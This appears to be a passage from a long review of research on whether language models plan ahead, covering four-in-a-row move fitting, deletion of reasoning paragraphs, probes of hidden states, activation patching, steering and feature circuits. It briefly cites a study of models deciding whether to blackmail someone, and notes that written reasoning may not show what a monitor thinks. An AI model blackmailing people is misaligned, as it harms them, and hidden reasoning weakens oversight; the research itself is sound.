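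Suppose a model must choose between two moves. Move A gives it three pieces in a line, which scores well, but the opponent's block also creates two threats at once. Move B makes no immediate threat.

| Move | Score after the move | Scores after two possible replies | Myopic value | Minimax value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −4 and 5 | 3 | −4 |
| B | 1 | 0 and 2 | 1 | 0 |

The myopic rule chooses A and minimax chooses B. Under the discounted rule, A is worth 3 − 7*γ* and B is worth 1 − *γ*, so the choice switches from A to B when *γ* passes one third.

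Real players don't follow any rule perfectly, so Chen and colleagues convert the values into probabilities:

*P*(*i*) = exp(*Vᵢ*) / Σⱼ exp(*Vⱼ*)

Here *P*(*i*) is the probability of choosing candidate *i*, and the sum runs over all the candidates. In the example, a myopic player chooses A 88% of the time and a minimax player chooses it 2% of the time. If the model plays A, that favors the myopic rule by a factor of about 49. The researchers add up this evidence over all of a model's moves. They fit the heuristic's weights separately for each rule.

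### The myopic rule predicts moves better

The myopic rule fitted better than minimax for all 13 models with enough usable trees. On turns where only one of the two rules predicted the actual move, the myopic rule was right 1,236 times and minimax 512 times. In the discounted rule, the fitted *γ* was near zero for every model. To test the fitting method, the researchers generated artificial moves from each rule. The method identified which rule had produced them for 12 of the 13 models, and the exception had the least data.

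The result for *γ* depends partly on the heuristic. When Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis with a more general set of patterns, *γ* was zero for ten models but 0.21 for GPT-OSS-120B at high effort, 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking and 0.44 for GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort. They describe these values as small, but a model with a *γ* of 0.44 would choose B in the example above, so its moves depend to some extent on the opponent's reply. The weight falls quickly with depth. A position at the end of a three-ply line has a weight of 0.19 when *γ* is 0.44, and 0.04 when *γ* is 0.21.

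"Myopic" is also a somewhat misleading name, because the heuristic already contains some foresight. Three opposing pieces in a line with an empty fourth square count as a threat because the opponent could win on the next move. A player who scores that pattern correctly will block it without writing down the opponent's reply. Of the fitted settings that Chen and colleagues compared, only the weight on the opponent's threats predicted which models won more. So the better players may have been looking at least one ply past their own move, even though the myopic rule doesn't count this as lookahead.

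The written trees may put minimax at a disadvantage too. The 140 hand-converted traces contain 800 candidate moves but only 186 opponent replies, so more than three quarters of the candidates have no written reply. The two rules give those candidates the same value. Minimax scores the other candidates after the opponent's reply, then compares them with candidates scored before any reply. An extra opposing piece usually makes a position look worse, so minimax will tend to undervalue the moves the model examined most closely, which may well be the ones it chooses. The test with artificial moves doesn't address this, because it assumes a player using deep search would compare incomplete lines in the same crude way.

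The trees don't explain how the model chose which candidate moves to list. For models that considered only a few moves, knowing which ones were listed made the final move much easier to predict. Such a model may have ruled out bad moves in its hidden states before writing anything, and that could involve lookahead that doesn't appear in the text.

### Deleting parts of the reasoning

Chen and colleagues also tested the models' reasoning by editing it. This is still a behavioral test, because they changed only text and observed only the resulting move.

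The researchers used three of the models. Claude Opus 4.7 first labeled each paragraph of a trace with the candidate move it belonged to and how many plies ahead it reached. The researchers then deleted some paragraphs, gave the model being tested the shortened reasoning as if it had just written it, and had it answer immediately. They always deleted the paragraphs that announced the final decision, since the model could otherwise copy its answer from them. The table gives the percentage of turns on which the move changed, for the three models in order.

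| Edit, besides deleting the final decision | Chosen move's branch | Largest rejected branch |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the whole branch | 32.0, 38.8, 60.2 | 1.2, 0.0, 0.4 |
| Restore its depth-1 paragraphs | 4.1, 2.5, 4.5 | 2.1, 0.0, 1.7 |
| Restore depth-2 paragraphs as well | 3.7, 2.1, 2.4 | 1.7, 0.0, 1.7 |

Deleting only the final decision from the written reasoning changed the move on at most 2.1% of turns. Deleting everything about the chosen move had a large effect, so the reasoning does influence the choice. The models still made the same move on 40% to 68% of turns, because they could often find it from the board and the remaining reasoning.

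Restoring the depth-1 paragraphs, which mention only the model's own possible moves, removed nearly all of the effect. Adding the depth-2 paragraphs, which deal only with the opponent's replies, lowered the rate by at most another 2.1 percentage points. The models nearly always returned to their original move even though paragraphs that looked three plies ahead, or that followed a line from the model's move through the reply, were still missing.

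Counting the steps in a model's written reasoning therefore doesn't show how many of those steps its choice depends on. If a model writes out a four-ply analysis, a monitor may be wrong to conclude that the model is choosing moves on that basis. The count can also be too low if the model looks ahead in its hidden states and writes down only the result.

### A shallow paragraph can contain a deep conclusion

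The deletion experiment has an important weakness. Suppose a model writes three paragraphs about a move. In the first it proposes the move, in the second it works through the opponent's reply and its own answer, and in the third it concludes that the move is the strongest on the board. The third paragraph mentions only the model's own move, so it counts as depth 1, even though the model could not have written it without the second. Restoring the third paragraph therefore gives the model the result of the deeper analysis even if the second stays deleted.

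This is a real possibility because Chen and colleagues label some paragraphs as closing a branch with a verdict, but restore paragraphs according to the moves they mention, whatever their label. The experiment shows that once the reasoning is complete, the model rarely needs the deeper paragraphs to choose its move, but those paragraphs may still have affected what the model wrote next.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) ran into a similar problem in *Thought Branches* when they edited the reasoning of four models in a scenario where a model can blackmail someone. When they replaced one sentence and let the model continue, every type of sentence seemed about equally important, partly because models often restated the missing idea later. They then kept regenerating the text until the idea stayed out of the rest of the reasoning, and sentences that formed a plan stood out as more influential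 on the decision. In the four-in-a-row experiment, the model had no room to restate a deleted idea, but a verdict left in the text could preserve it in the same way.

Unnatural edits can also give misleading results. Macar and colleagues found that inserting handwritten sentences, or sentences from other traces, had little effect on the final decision, while inserting sentences that the model itself might have written at that point had much larger effects. They compared insertions, so the finding applies only loosely to deletions, but the model would also be unlikely to write a trace with missing paragraphs.

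A better test would cut the reasoning just before the deep analysis of a move and have the model rewrite the rest many times. The model would find a strong reply for the opponent in only some runs. If it drops the move mainly in those runs, the deep analysis probably matters. To avoid relying on the written reasoning, researchers could use pairs of positions that differ by one piece, where that piece changes the best move only through what happens three or more plies later. A myopic player would usually make the same move in both positions.

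The fitted rules also favor a shallow account, and they don't depend on the deletion experiment, so the two results together are stronger evidence than either alone. They make it likely that these models used little of the deep search they wrote, but don't rule out that they used some.

### Whether other tasks and newer models show the same pattern

These findings come from one game and from 2025 models. Nobody appears to have repeated the study on the leading models of late 2026. The analysis also did not cover the tournament's proprietary models, so any of them could have used deep search undetected.

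Chen and colleagues suggest several reasons for the myopia. Models may be bad at carrying a result from the end of a long line back to the move that began it. Or it may be sensible for them to ignore deep lines, because they track the board less reliably the further ahead they look. A model that updates the board correctly 90% of the time at each ply will have the right position four plies ahead only about 66% of the time.

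In *LinTree*, Kang, Teh and Lee (2026) provide some evidence for the first explanation. They trained a small language model to solve three kinds of puzzle by writing out its search, including Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. Although the model had access to everything it had already tried, it did not reliably beat a search program whose scoring model was given only the current position and the goal. The language model solved more puzzles with less searching when each written step also identified the earlier position it continued from, so part of its difficulty had been keeping track of the search tree.

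Training can make written search more useful. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2025) trained models to write out a search tree before moving and reported stronger play in games including chess and Hex. This is the best reason to doubt that myopia is permanent in language models. Developers who reward a model for winning long games may teach it to use its own analysis, whether or not they intend to.

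*CubeBench* (2025) tested GPT-5, whose reasoning Chen and colleagues could not read, on a puzzle like the Rubik's Cube. GPT-5 remained accurate on problems up to four moves deep, but every model failed at eight. The strongest models seemed to search for solutions when simple methods failed. But an agent can do some of that searching by turning the cube and seeing what happens, so solving a four-move problem does not prove that it looked four moves ahead.

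Results from small models are less encouraging. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, used reinforcement learning to train models of up to 1.5 billion parameters to play tic-tac-toe. The best model's accuracy fell from 73% to 44% when the prompt drew the board with characters instead of describing it in words. Its hidden states represented whose turn it was and how far the game had gone much more clearly than they represented forced wins or blocks. A model this small may lack the capacity for search, so the result is weak evidence about larger ones.

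How much a player loses by not looking ahead depends on the task. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) proves that choosing each action by an immediate score can lead to arbitrarily bad results over a long task, and that considering more alternatives doesn't solve the problem. Even one step of lookahead gives a better worst-case guarantee. Looking ahead matters less in four-in-a-row, because many dangers are already visible on the board as lines of two or three pieces. A model could therefore play it fairly well without looking far ahead, and still fail at a task where early mistakes leave no visible sign.

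## What probes can read about a model's future output

The four-in-a-row studies examined only moves and written reasoning, so they could not detect lookahead that stayed in a model's hidden states. Probes, which predict later output from earlier hidden states, are the simplest tool for finding it. But a probe's accuracy, high or low, doesn't prove whether the model planned.

### How a probe works

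Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model has settled on an animal character before it starts writing a story. She runs the model on a thousand prompts, saves the hidden state at the last token of each prompt, and labels it with the animal that appears in the story. She trains the probe on 60% of these labeled states, uses another 20% to choose settings such as which layer to read, and scores the probe on the remaining 20%.

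A linear probe uses this formula:

*p* = softmax(*Ah* + *b*)

Here *h* is the hidden state, *A* is a grid of weights with one row per animal, and *b* adds a constant for each animal. Together they give each animal a score. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. If four animals have scores of 2, 0, 0 and 0, the first gets a probability of 71%. Training adjusts *A* and *b* to make the correct label more probable and leaves the language model unchanged.

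An MLP probe has a small layer between the hidden state and the scores, so it can respond to combinations of numbers that a weighted sum misses. Either kind of probe can predict a quantity, such as the length of a response, by outputting a single number. The researcher then reports how well the predictions correlate with the true values.

### What to compare a score with

If 70% of the stories are about rabbits, a probe that always predicts "rabbit" is right 70% of the time without using the hidden state. A probe therefore has to beat a baseline that uses only how common each answer is. When the target is a word in running text, a stricter baseline is a bigram model, which predicts each word from the one before it.

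A probe that beats these baselines may still have learned the task by itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this with probes trained to identify parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. Their control task gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed, random part of speech, so a probe could succeed only by memorizing the assignments. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

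Hewitt and Liang's linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of 26.0 points. An MLP probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points, and its 0.1-point advantage on the real task may have come from its greater capacity. When they shrank the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, its selectivity rose to 16.6 points and its accuracy on the real task hardly changed.

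*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as evidence that the hidden states encode the property. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the design of the control tasks. In English, "love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but in the control task it always has the same label. This makes the control a different kind of problem, which may explain some of the gap between the two scores.

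A control can be designed to test for a specific shortcut that a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from written reasoning will work when patched into another run. States from early positions work more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One of the study's controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Researchers probing for response length could likewise shuffle the labels among prompts of equal length to measure how much of the score comes from prompt length.

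Researchers can also train the same probe on a network with random weights. The hidden states of an untrained network still contain information about the prompt, which may be enough to predict some outputs. Only the amount by which the probe scores higher on the trained model than on the random network can reflect what the model learned in training.

The test prompts should also cover different topics from the training prompts, since otherwise the probe may just learn that stories about ponds contain frogs. This doesn't remove regularities that hold for every topic, such as long questions getting long answers. A more direct check is to train a separate predictor on the prompt text alone and see whether the probe does better.

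### From the next few words to the whole response

Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, tested how much information a single hidden state contains about tokens beyond the next one. For example, GPT-J-6B continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City", and they asked whether the hidden state at "in" already contains information about "York". Their best method inserted the hidden state into the model's run on a different prompt, a prompt they had trained to bring out the later tokens. Its accuracy peaked at more than 48%, compared with 20.1% for a bigram model.

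Much of this accuracy may come from completing stock phrases. Accuracy for the token after the next one was 95% where GPT-J was most confident of the next token and 26% where it was least confident. Pal and colleagues also tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favors predictable text.

*Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used the hidden states of the prompt to predict six attributes of the whole response: its length, its number of reasoning steps, the animal in a story, the option the model would choose after explaining itself, whether that option would be correct, and whether the model's stance on a factual statement would match the truth. MLP probes predicted all six better than chance in several open models. Within a model family, the probes did better on larger models. Probes trained on one set of prompts also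 worked on another, though less accurately, such as when probes trained on grade-school mathematics were tested on harder problems. Dong and colleagues concluded that models plan part of their response as soon as they have read the prompt.

Dong and colleagues also asked models to estimate the length of their answers before giving them. These estimates were much worse than the probe's, and those of base models (which have had no training as assistants) had almost no correlation with the true length. Dong and colleagues infer that hidden states hold planning information that the models cannot report. But the comparison favors the probe, which was trained on many responses with exact token counts, while the models had at most a few examples in the prompt. The probe may also have learned which kinds of question get long answers, which it could do even if the models had not planned their particular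 answers.

### The animal in the story

Output can be predictable without being planned. Hanna and Ameisen illustrate this objection with the series 0, 2, 4, 6, and it applies to all of these results. They tested it on one of the attributes Dong and colleagues studied, the animal in a story.

They gave models the first sentences of 1,000 children's stories and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. They kept the cases with the four most common animals, which usually left at least 600, and trained an MLP probe on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. For Llama-3-8B, one of the models Dong and colleagues had used, the probe's F1 score (a measure of accuracy that counts both misses and false alarms) was 0.6 to 0.7 at every layer but the first, close to the original result. The scores were near 0.6 for two of the Qwen3 models and below 0.5 for the others.

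Hanna and Ameisen then paired each prompt with one that had led to a different animal. At every layer, they replaced the hidden state at the first prompt's last token with the one from the second prompt. If the probe had detected the model's choice of animal, the story should then have contained the second prompt's animal. This happened in fewer than 10% of cases for every model they tested, and the animal changed at all in fewer than 30%.

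So the probe had mostly decoded information that did not determine the animal. But the test doesn't rule out an early choice. The patch covered only one position, so the model could still use the rest of the original prompt. It might have stored the same choice there, or it could have worked out the choice again from that text. Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that a strong effect might require changing several representations at once. They still think planning is unlikely here, because "small, curious" could describe almost any animal and the model had no need to pick a fox in advance.

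### Following the answer through written reasoning

Dong and colleagues mostly read hidden states before the response began. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, followed them through the whole of a model's written reasoning. Their probe, Tele-Lens, has this formula:

*P* = softmax(GeLU((*H* + *E*)*A*)*BL*)

*H* is the hidden state at one token and layer. *A* compresses it to 256 numbers, GeLU is a nonlinear function, and *B* expands the result back to the original size. *L* is the language model's own output layer, which converts *B*'s output into a score for every token in the vocabulary. *E* specifies how many tokens ahead to predict and is omitted when the target is the final answer. To predict the length of the reasoning, Xu and colleagues replaced the output layer with one that outputs a single number.

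The researchers studied Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model, and a 7-billion-parameter model that they trained on the test tasks by reinforcement learning. The smaller model's reasoning was about an eighth as long as Qwen3-32B's and much more regular, and they regard its results as an upper bound on planning.

Three of the 12 tasks (Parity, Cycle and Subsum) need many explicit steps. In Parity, the model decides whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. In Cycle, it decides whether a path connects two points in a graph. In Subsum, it finds the last digit of the largest sum it can make from a list without using neighboring numbers. The other nine tasks covered mathematics, logic puzzles, reading, common sense and factual knowledge. Xu and colleagues converted the mathematics problems to multiple choice so that every answer in the study was one of 20 tokens.

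On Parity, the probe couldn't predict the answer until the model had counted the last digit. The table gives the probe's probability for the final answer at successive points in the count. Guessing would give 0.50.

| Model | After third-to-last digit | After second-to-last digit | After last digit | Highest value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B model | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

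A model that counts one digit at a time and never looks ahead would produce exactly this pattern. Parity is a good test because the parity of the running count is a poor predictor of the final answer. In the sequences that Xu and colleagues print, roughly half the digits are the one being counted, so the last digit is about as likely to change the answer as not. If that digit were rare, the parity of the running count would usually match the final answer, and a probe could score well without any lookahead.

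The behavioral evidence is consistent with this. When Qwen3-32B had to answer without written reasoning, it got 46.8% right on Parity and 45.4% on Cycle, no better than guessing. In the Cycle examples that Xu and colleagues show, the probe's predictions also stayed flat until the model had written out a complete path or loop.

The probe's accuracy fell quickly for later tokens. For the 7B model, its top five guesses included the correct token more than half the time for the next two tokens, and accuracy then declined up to the eighth. Accuracy stayed higher further ahead on Parity and Cycle, but the reasoning in those tasks follows a fixed pattern, such as a numbered list of links, much like Hanna and Ameisen's 0, 2, 4, 6. Accuracy was much lower for Qwen3-32B.

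Probes for the length of the reasoning were unreliable on most tasks. They did well on Parity and Subsum, where a longer input leads to longer reasoning, so a probe only needs to detect the length of the input. They did poorly on Cycle, where the length of the reasoning depends on how far apart two points are along a path, which the model can't tell from the length of the input. This is also a reason to doubt Dong and colleagues' results on length and reasoning steps. A complicated mathematics problem usually needs more steps, and a probe could learn that from the wording.

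### When the model knows more than the probe finds

On tasks that depend more on knowledge, the probe could often predict the answer from the first few tokens of the reasoning. Xu and colleagues used this to skip the reasoning whenever the early prediction had high confidence. Qwen3-32B then skipped the reasoning on 16.2% of common-sense questions, 12.4% of questions from the knowledge test MMLU, and none of the Parity problems. Its average accuracy across the tasks fell by only 0.03 percentage points.

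Yet on almost every task, the early probe was less accurate than Qwen3-32B answering directly. The table gives the model's own accuracy, in percent, on some of the tasks.

| Task | Guessing | Direct answer | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 50 | 46.8 | 80.9 |
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 20 | 49.0 | 97.9 |
| Common sense (CSQA) | 20 | 77.6 | 82.3 |
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 25 | 78.8 | 91.4 |

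Xu and colleagues take the weak early signal as evidence that the hidden states contain only a rough impression of the answer, not the result of a precise plan. But Qwen3-32B's direct answers show that it can work out most MMLU answers before writing any reasoning. If a probe recovers fewer of them, the model still has the ability, and the probe's failure to detect it needs explaining.

The model may not have computed the answer at that point. With reasoning mode on, it is about to write something like "Okay, let's see", and it can compute the answer later. In that case, both estimates are right, because they describe the model under different conditions.

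The probe may also have missed information at the first five tokens because it had little training data from those positions. Xu and colleagues trained it on a 5% sample of the tokens in Qwen3-32B's reasoning, which often ran to thousands of tokens. Unless they sampled the opening more heavily, the first five tokens made up a tiny part of the training data. A probe trained only on those positions might have recovered more.

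Researchers could distinguish these explanations by training the same kind of probe on hidden states from just before a direct answer, where the model must already have computed its choice. If the probe recovers nearly all the answers there but few at the start of written reasoning, the model probably delays the computation. If it misses many in both places, the probe is at fault. The comparison doesn't work for the 7B model, because Xu and colleagues took its direct answers from a separately trained model.

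### Measuring shared information instead of accuracy

Probe accuracy depends on how hard the target is to predict as well as on what the hidden state contains. *Internal Planning in Language Models* illustrates this with an example similar to this one. Let *X* be a random number from 1 to 10. The first target is always 0, and the second equals *X* half the time and is 0 otherwise. A probe that receives *X* predicts the first target perfectly, although *X* contains no information about it. The probe often gets the second target wrong, even though *X* contains 1.66 bits of information about it.

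The study therefore estimates mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

*I*(*Z*₁; *Z*₂) = Σ *p*(*z*₁, *z*₂) log [*p*(*z*₁, *z*₂) / (*p*(*z*₁) *p*(*z*₂))]

Mutual information is zero when the variables are independent. Hidden states contain far too many numbers to calculate it directly, so the researchers trained networks to compress them into codes. *Z*₁ is one of 256 codes for the model's computation on the opening text, and *Z*₂ is one of 64 codes for the final hidden state at a later position. The networks learned only to reconstruct hidden states, without labels for future output. The researchers then counted how often each pair of codes occurred together.

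One study trained small GPT-style models on different tasks. On an artificial grammar, where nearby symbols mostly determine the next one, the information about future tokens fell to about a fifth of its initial level by ten tokens ahead. It stayed comparatively high on a path-finding task, where the model received a shuffled list of links and had to write a route between two fixed points. On short routes with two intermediate stops, the computation before the first output contained more information about the second stop than the first. Working backward from the goal would produce this pattern, but so might lower uncertainty about the second stop.

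Every graph also had two valid routes and at least one decoy that led elsewhere. When a model trained on ordinary next-token prediction found one valid route, its earlier hidden states held more information about the other valid route than about a decoy, 7.6 times as much when routes were short and 1.45 times as much when they were long. The prompt listed the decoy's links too, so simply copying the prompt can't explain the difference. The model must have computed something about which routes reach the goal.

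These figures can be compared only within one task, because the researchers scaled each set of results to its own maximum. Compression also discarded a great deal, reducing nearly 600,000 numbers to one of 256 codes on the short routes. Mutual information has the same basic limit as probe accuracy, since two variables can share information without one affecting the other. For example, the model's hidden states contained information about the route it did not take, which never appeared in its output.

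### Reading the next paragraph

In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to recover a whole paragraph from Llama-3.2-3B's hidden states at the line break before it. They used two methods. The first uses a linear map to convert the hidden states into a summary vector, which a separate system turns into text. The second copies the hidden states into a run with an otherwise blank prompt and lets the model continue. The table gives the average similarity of the resulting text to the real paragraph, where 1 is a perfect match.

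| How the text was produced | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Blank prompt | 0.20 |
| Hidden states copied into a blank prompt | 0.43 |
| Blank prompt plus the paragraph's first five tokens | 0.50 |
| Linear map to a summary vector | 0.55 |
| Full original context | 0.82 |

The hidden states at the break were therefore about as informative as the next five tokens. With the linear map, 76% of the decoded paragraphs were at least on a related subject, compared with 43% with copying. But only 3% of the linear map's paragraphs shared moderately specific details, compared with 15% with copying. Neither method recovered all the information in the hidden states, so each score is a lower bound on what they contained.

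However, the scores may be too high as a measure of planning. Paragraphs in one document usually share a subject, so a decoder that recovers only that subject will seem to predict the next paragraph. A blank prompt is too weak a baseline to reveal this, and another paragraph from the same document would be better.

Another experiment avoids the problem by changing the subject between paragraphs, for example from blockchain to Mayan architecture. Pochinkov and colleagues applied the copying method to Gemma-2-9B at each token around the break. Across 20 topic pairs, the average similarity to the second topic was 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. The model seems to form most of its representation of the next paragraph only when it reaches that paragraph. Attempts to decode an outline of the whole document from the end of the prompt were less successful, with only 24%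 of the outlines matching the real one in even minimal detail.

### Why probes overstate planning, and why they miss it

Probe results overstate planning when the probe decodes something that follows directly from the input, as with the length of the reasoning on Parity. A predictor trained on the prompt alone can reveal this error, but control tasks with random labels don't, because the hidden states do contain the information. Probe results also overstate planning when the model never uses the decoded information. Comparing scores can't reveal this, so researchers have to change the hidden states and observe the output, as Hanna and Ameisen did with the animals.

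Probes can miss a plan because they read the wrong position. Dong and colleagues found that their probes did well at the start of a response, worse in the middle and better again near the end. They suggest that the model starts with an overview, then works token by token. But they trained the probes on the prompt's hidden states and applied them unchanged to later positions. The model may have kept the same information throughout but stored it differently, or left it at an earlier position where later computation could retrieve it.

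A search for a model's plan can also fail because it targets the wrong thing. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen3 models Spanish sentences that called for a noun such as "pulpo" (octopus). The few internal features they found for the planned noun responded to the English word, so a search for the Spanish word alone would have missed them. A plan can also include the steps but not the result, as when someone knows exactly how to add up a long column of figures but has no idea of the total. If a model had planned to count the digits one by one, Xu and colleagues' probe for the final answer would still perform at chance.

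Finally, the information may be in a form that the probe cannot decode. In *Future Lens*, the trained prompt was on average about 25 percentage points more accurate than the best of the other methods, which included linear probes. The trained prompt could use the model's later layers to decode the hidden state. On the artificial grammar, even MLP probes clearly beat guessing only for the next token, although the mutual-information estimate showed a dependence that faded gradually over about ten tokens. A more powerful probe would miss less, but it would also be better able to compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the hidden state.

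## Testing whether an internal plan causes the output

A probe can decode a future word from hidden states that play no part in producing it. To find out whether a plan affects the output, researchers change the hidden states and see what the model does next. They have used such tests to find short-range planning in language models, and much longer plans in a small network that plays a puzzle game. The tests can give false positives, because a change may produce the expected output by a route the model doesn't normally use. They can also give false negatives, because a change may do nothing if the model holds a second copy of the plan.

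### What the test has to show

Hanna and Ameisen count a representation as a plan only if it causes both the later word (forward planning) and the words that prepare for it (backward planning). In "The capital of Texas is Austin", removing the representation of Austin could stop the model from writing "Austin" without making "is" any less likely. An experiment that records only the final word therefore can't establish backward planning.

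*What's the plan?* defines planning more loosely than Hanna and Ameisen do. An early representation of any property of the later word, such as its sound, is enough for forward planning. A model that uses its plan to choose unhelpful words still counts as planning, though unsuccessfully, whereas under Hanna and Ameisen's definition it would not be planning.

### Patching, ablation, steering and feature circuits

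Suppose a model gives "an" a probability of 0.9 after "Someone who handles financial records is". In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on a second prompt, perhaps one that describes a plumber, and saves the hidden state at one layer and position. She then runs the first prompt again and puts the saved state in the corresponding place. All later computation uses the new state. Nainani and colleagues write the effect as:

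*IE* = *m*(*x* | do(*a* = *a′*)) − *m*(*x*)

Here *x* is the first prompt, *m* is the quantity she measures, *a* is the original hidden state and *a′* is its replacement. If the probability of "an" falls to 0.3, the effect is −0.6. She can conclude that something in that hidden state affects the article, but not yet that it is the noun, because the two states also differ in everything else that distinguishes the prompts.

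Ablation removes a representation, usually by setting it to zero. If zeroing the representation of "accountant" makes "an" less likely, the model was relying on it in that run.

Steering adds a direction *v* to the hidden state at a chosen strength *α*:

*h′* = *h* + *αv*

Steering the model along a direction *v* shows what that direction can make the model do, which is weaker evidence about what the model does without steering. *What's the plan?* computes *v* by averaging the hidden states over questions that call for one answer and subtracting the average over questions that call for another.

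A feature circuit is a map of how a model arrived at one output. Hidden states mix many concepts together, so researchers first train a transcoder, a small network that imitates one MLP layer:

*z* = *f*(*W*₁*h* + *b*₁)
*y* = *W*₂*z* + *b*₂

A transcoder takes the layer's input *h*, computes an intermediate vector *z*, and uses it to produce *y*, an approximation of the layer's output. Training keeps most of the numbers in *z* at zero, so that each one, called a feature, ideally responds to a single concept. Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders with 163,840 features per layer. They then held fixed the model's attention patterns and the factors it uses to rescale hidden states, which made the influence of one feature on the next a simple sum that they could calculate exactly.

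In the circuit for "an", the words of the description activate an "accountant" feature, which activates features that promote "an". The circuit covers only one prompt and leaves out any effect features have by changing where the model attends. It is best treated as a detailed hypothesis that can be tested by ablating or boosting its features.

### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen gave five Qwen3 models prompts with one completed example followed by a description like the one of an accountant, and checked whether the next word was "a" or "an". Of their 458 nouns, 353 take "a". A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time with no lookahead, so only the nouns that take "an" test for planning.

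A second task used 360 small subtraction problems. After "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the model has to choose "is" because the next word will be "1". Since "are" is the more common answer, the problems that require "is" are the ones that test planning.

| Parameters | Writes "an" when it should | Planning features before "an" | Writes "is" when it should |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | Never | Very few | Fails |
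| 4 billion | Sometimes | Many when right, far fewer when wrong | Slightly less often than chance |
| 8 billion | More often | Many when right, far fewer when wrong | Always |
| 14 billion | Over 80% of the time | Many whether right or wrong | Always |

When the researchers supplied the wrong verb, the smaller models still gave the right number, producing phrases such as "there are 1 dog". Their failure on the dog examples was therefore not due to bad arithmetic.

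Hanna and Ameisen counted a feature as a planning feature if it was active at the last word of the prompt and either promoted the expected noun or responded mostly to texts containing it. Zeroing these features made "an" less likely on prompts the models had answered correctly. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely on prompts the models had got wrong. This also worked on the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Multiplying has no effect on an inactive feature, so the models had already begun to represent the noun on the prompts where boosting worked. They had some lookahead that a behavioral test of their article choice would have missed.

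Neither change had much effect where the right answer was "a". The models seem to write "a" by default and to need the plan only to override it.

As a control, the researchers changed the same number of randomly chosen active features. Zeroing these features occasionally did some harm, but boosting them did not help. So the improvement did not come merely from disturbing the model enough to change its default behavior.

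The "accountant" feature might still promote "an" directly, because the two words often occur together. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen boosted the planning features while holding all the other features fixed. The effect was much smaller, and boosting them now hurt as often as it helped. Most of the influence must therefore pass through intermediate features, such as those that promote "an". The model might also treat "an accountant" as a single unit, like a long word. That explanation is much less plausible for "is 1 dog left", where the models also planned.

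*What's the plan?* found a similar effect in 23 models, some with only 1 billion parameters. It used 20 pairs of nouns that take different articles, such as "eye" and "heart", and steered at a single token near the end of a question. Steering toward "heart" made the models answer "heart" more often and write "a" before the noun more often.

This is compatible with the finding that the smallest Qwen3 models never chose "an", because the two studies measured different things. A model whose preference for "an" rises from 5% to 15% has responded to steering, but it will still usually write "a". The steering direction may also carry a preference for "a" or "an" directly, in addition to the noun, because it comes from questions whose answers need different articles. Holding later features fixed, as Hanna and Ameisen did, would help separate the effect of the noun from that of the article preference.

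### Planning and improvising in code

The article task tests for planning only one word beyond the next token. Nainani and colleagues looked for longer plans in programs written by Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google. They used 60 basic programming problems that the instruction-tuned version solves. As in the test described earlier, they subtracted an internal direction for a later token and checked whether the text leading up to that token changed too.

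The model has 26 layers with about 16,000 features each, so testing every feature at every position of a 100-token text would take about 40 million trials. The researchers therefore began with the 20,000 to 30,000 features that best explained the next token. From these, they kept the ones that favored some later token and tested them in groups.

In one problem, the model had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which it did by writing "key=lambda x: x[1]" inside the sorting command. When it was about to write the comma before "key", a feature already promoted the "1" that comes eight tokens later. When that feature was suppressed, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its test. The comma was useful only because more instructions would follow it, so this is a good example of backward planning.

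The method classified 24 of the 60 problems, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. The base version of the model, before instruction tuning, solved all 11 of the improvised problems but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. If the labels were unrelated to difficulty, all six failures would fall among the planned problems only about 1.3% of the time. The labels therefore seem to reflect a real difference between the problems, although harder problems could both require planning and be the ones the base model fails to solve.

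Some of the base model's failures came from bad plans. In a problem about tetrahedral numbers, it had features for both the "2" in the correct formula and a minus sign from a wrong one. Suppressing the minus-sign features led it to the correct formula. Because a model can plan and still fail, its failure rate is weak evidence of whether it looks ahead.

The other 36 problems don't count as evidence against planning, because the method leaves unclear cases undecided. Nainani and colleagues also found features that favored one relevant token among several unrelated ones. Suppressing such a feature might change the program for reasons that don't involve the plan.

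### A Sokoban agent on which the methods agree

The clearest evidence of internal planning comes from the DRC, a much smaller network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. A box pushed into a corner can't come out, so a bad early move can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network has about 1.3 million parameters and learned from rewards alone, with no built-in simulator of the game. Before each move, it runs three layers three times. Its hidden state is laid out like the board, with a list of numbers for every square.

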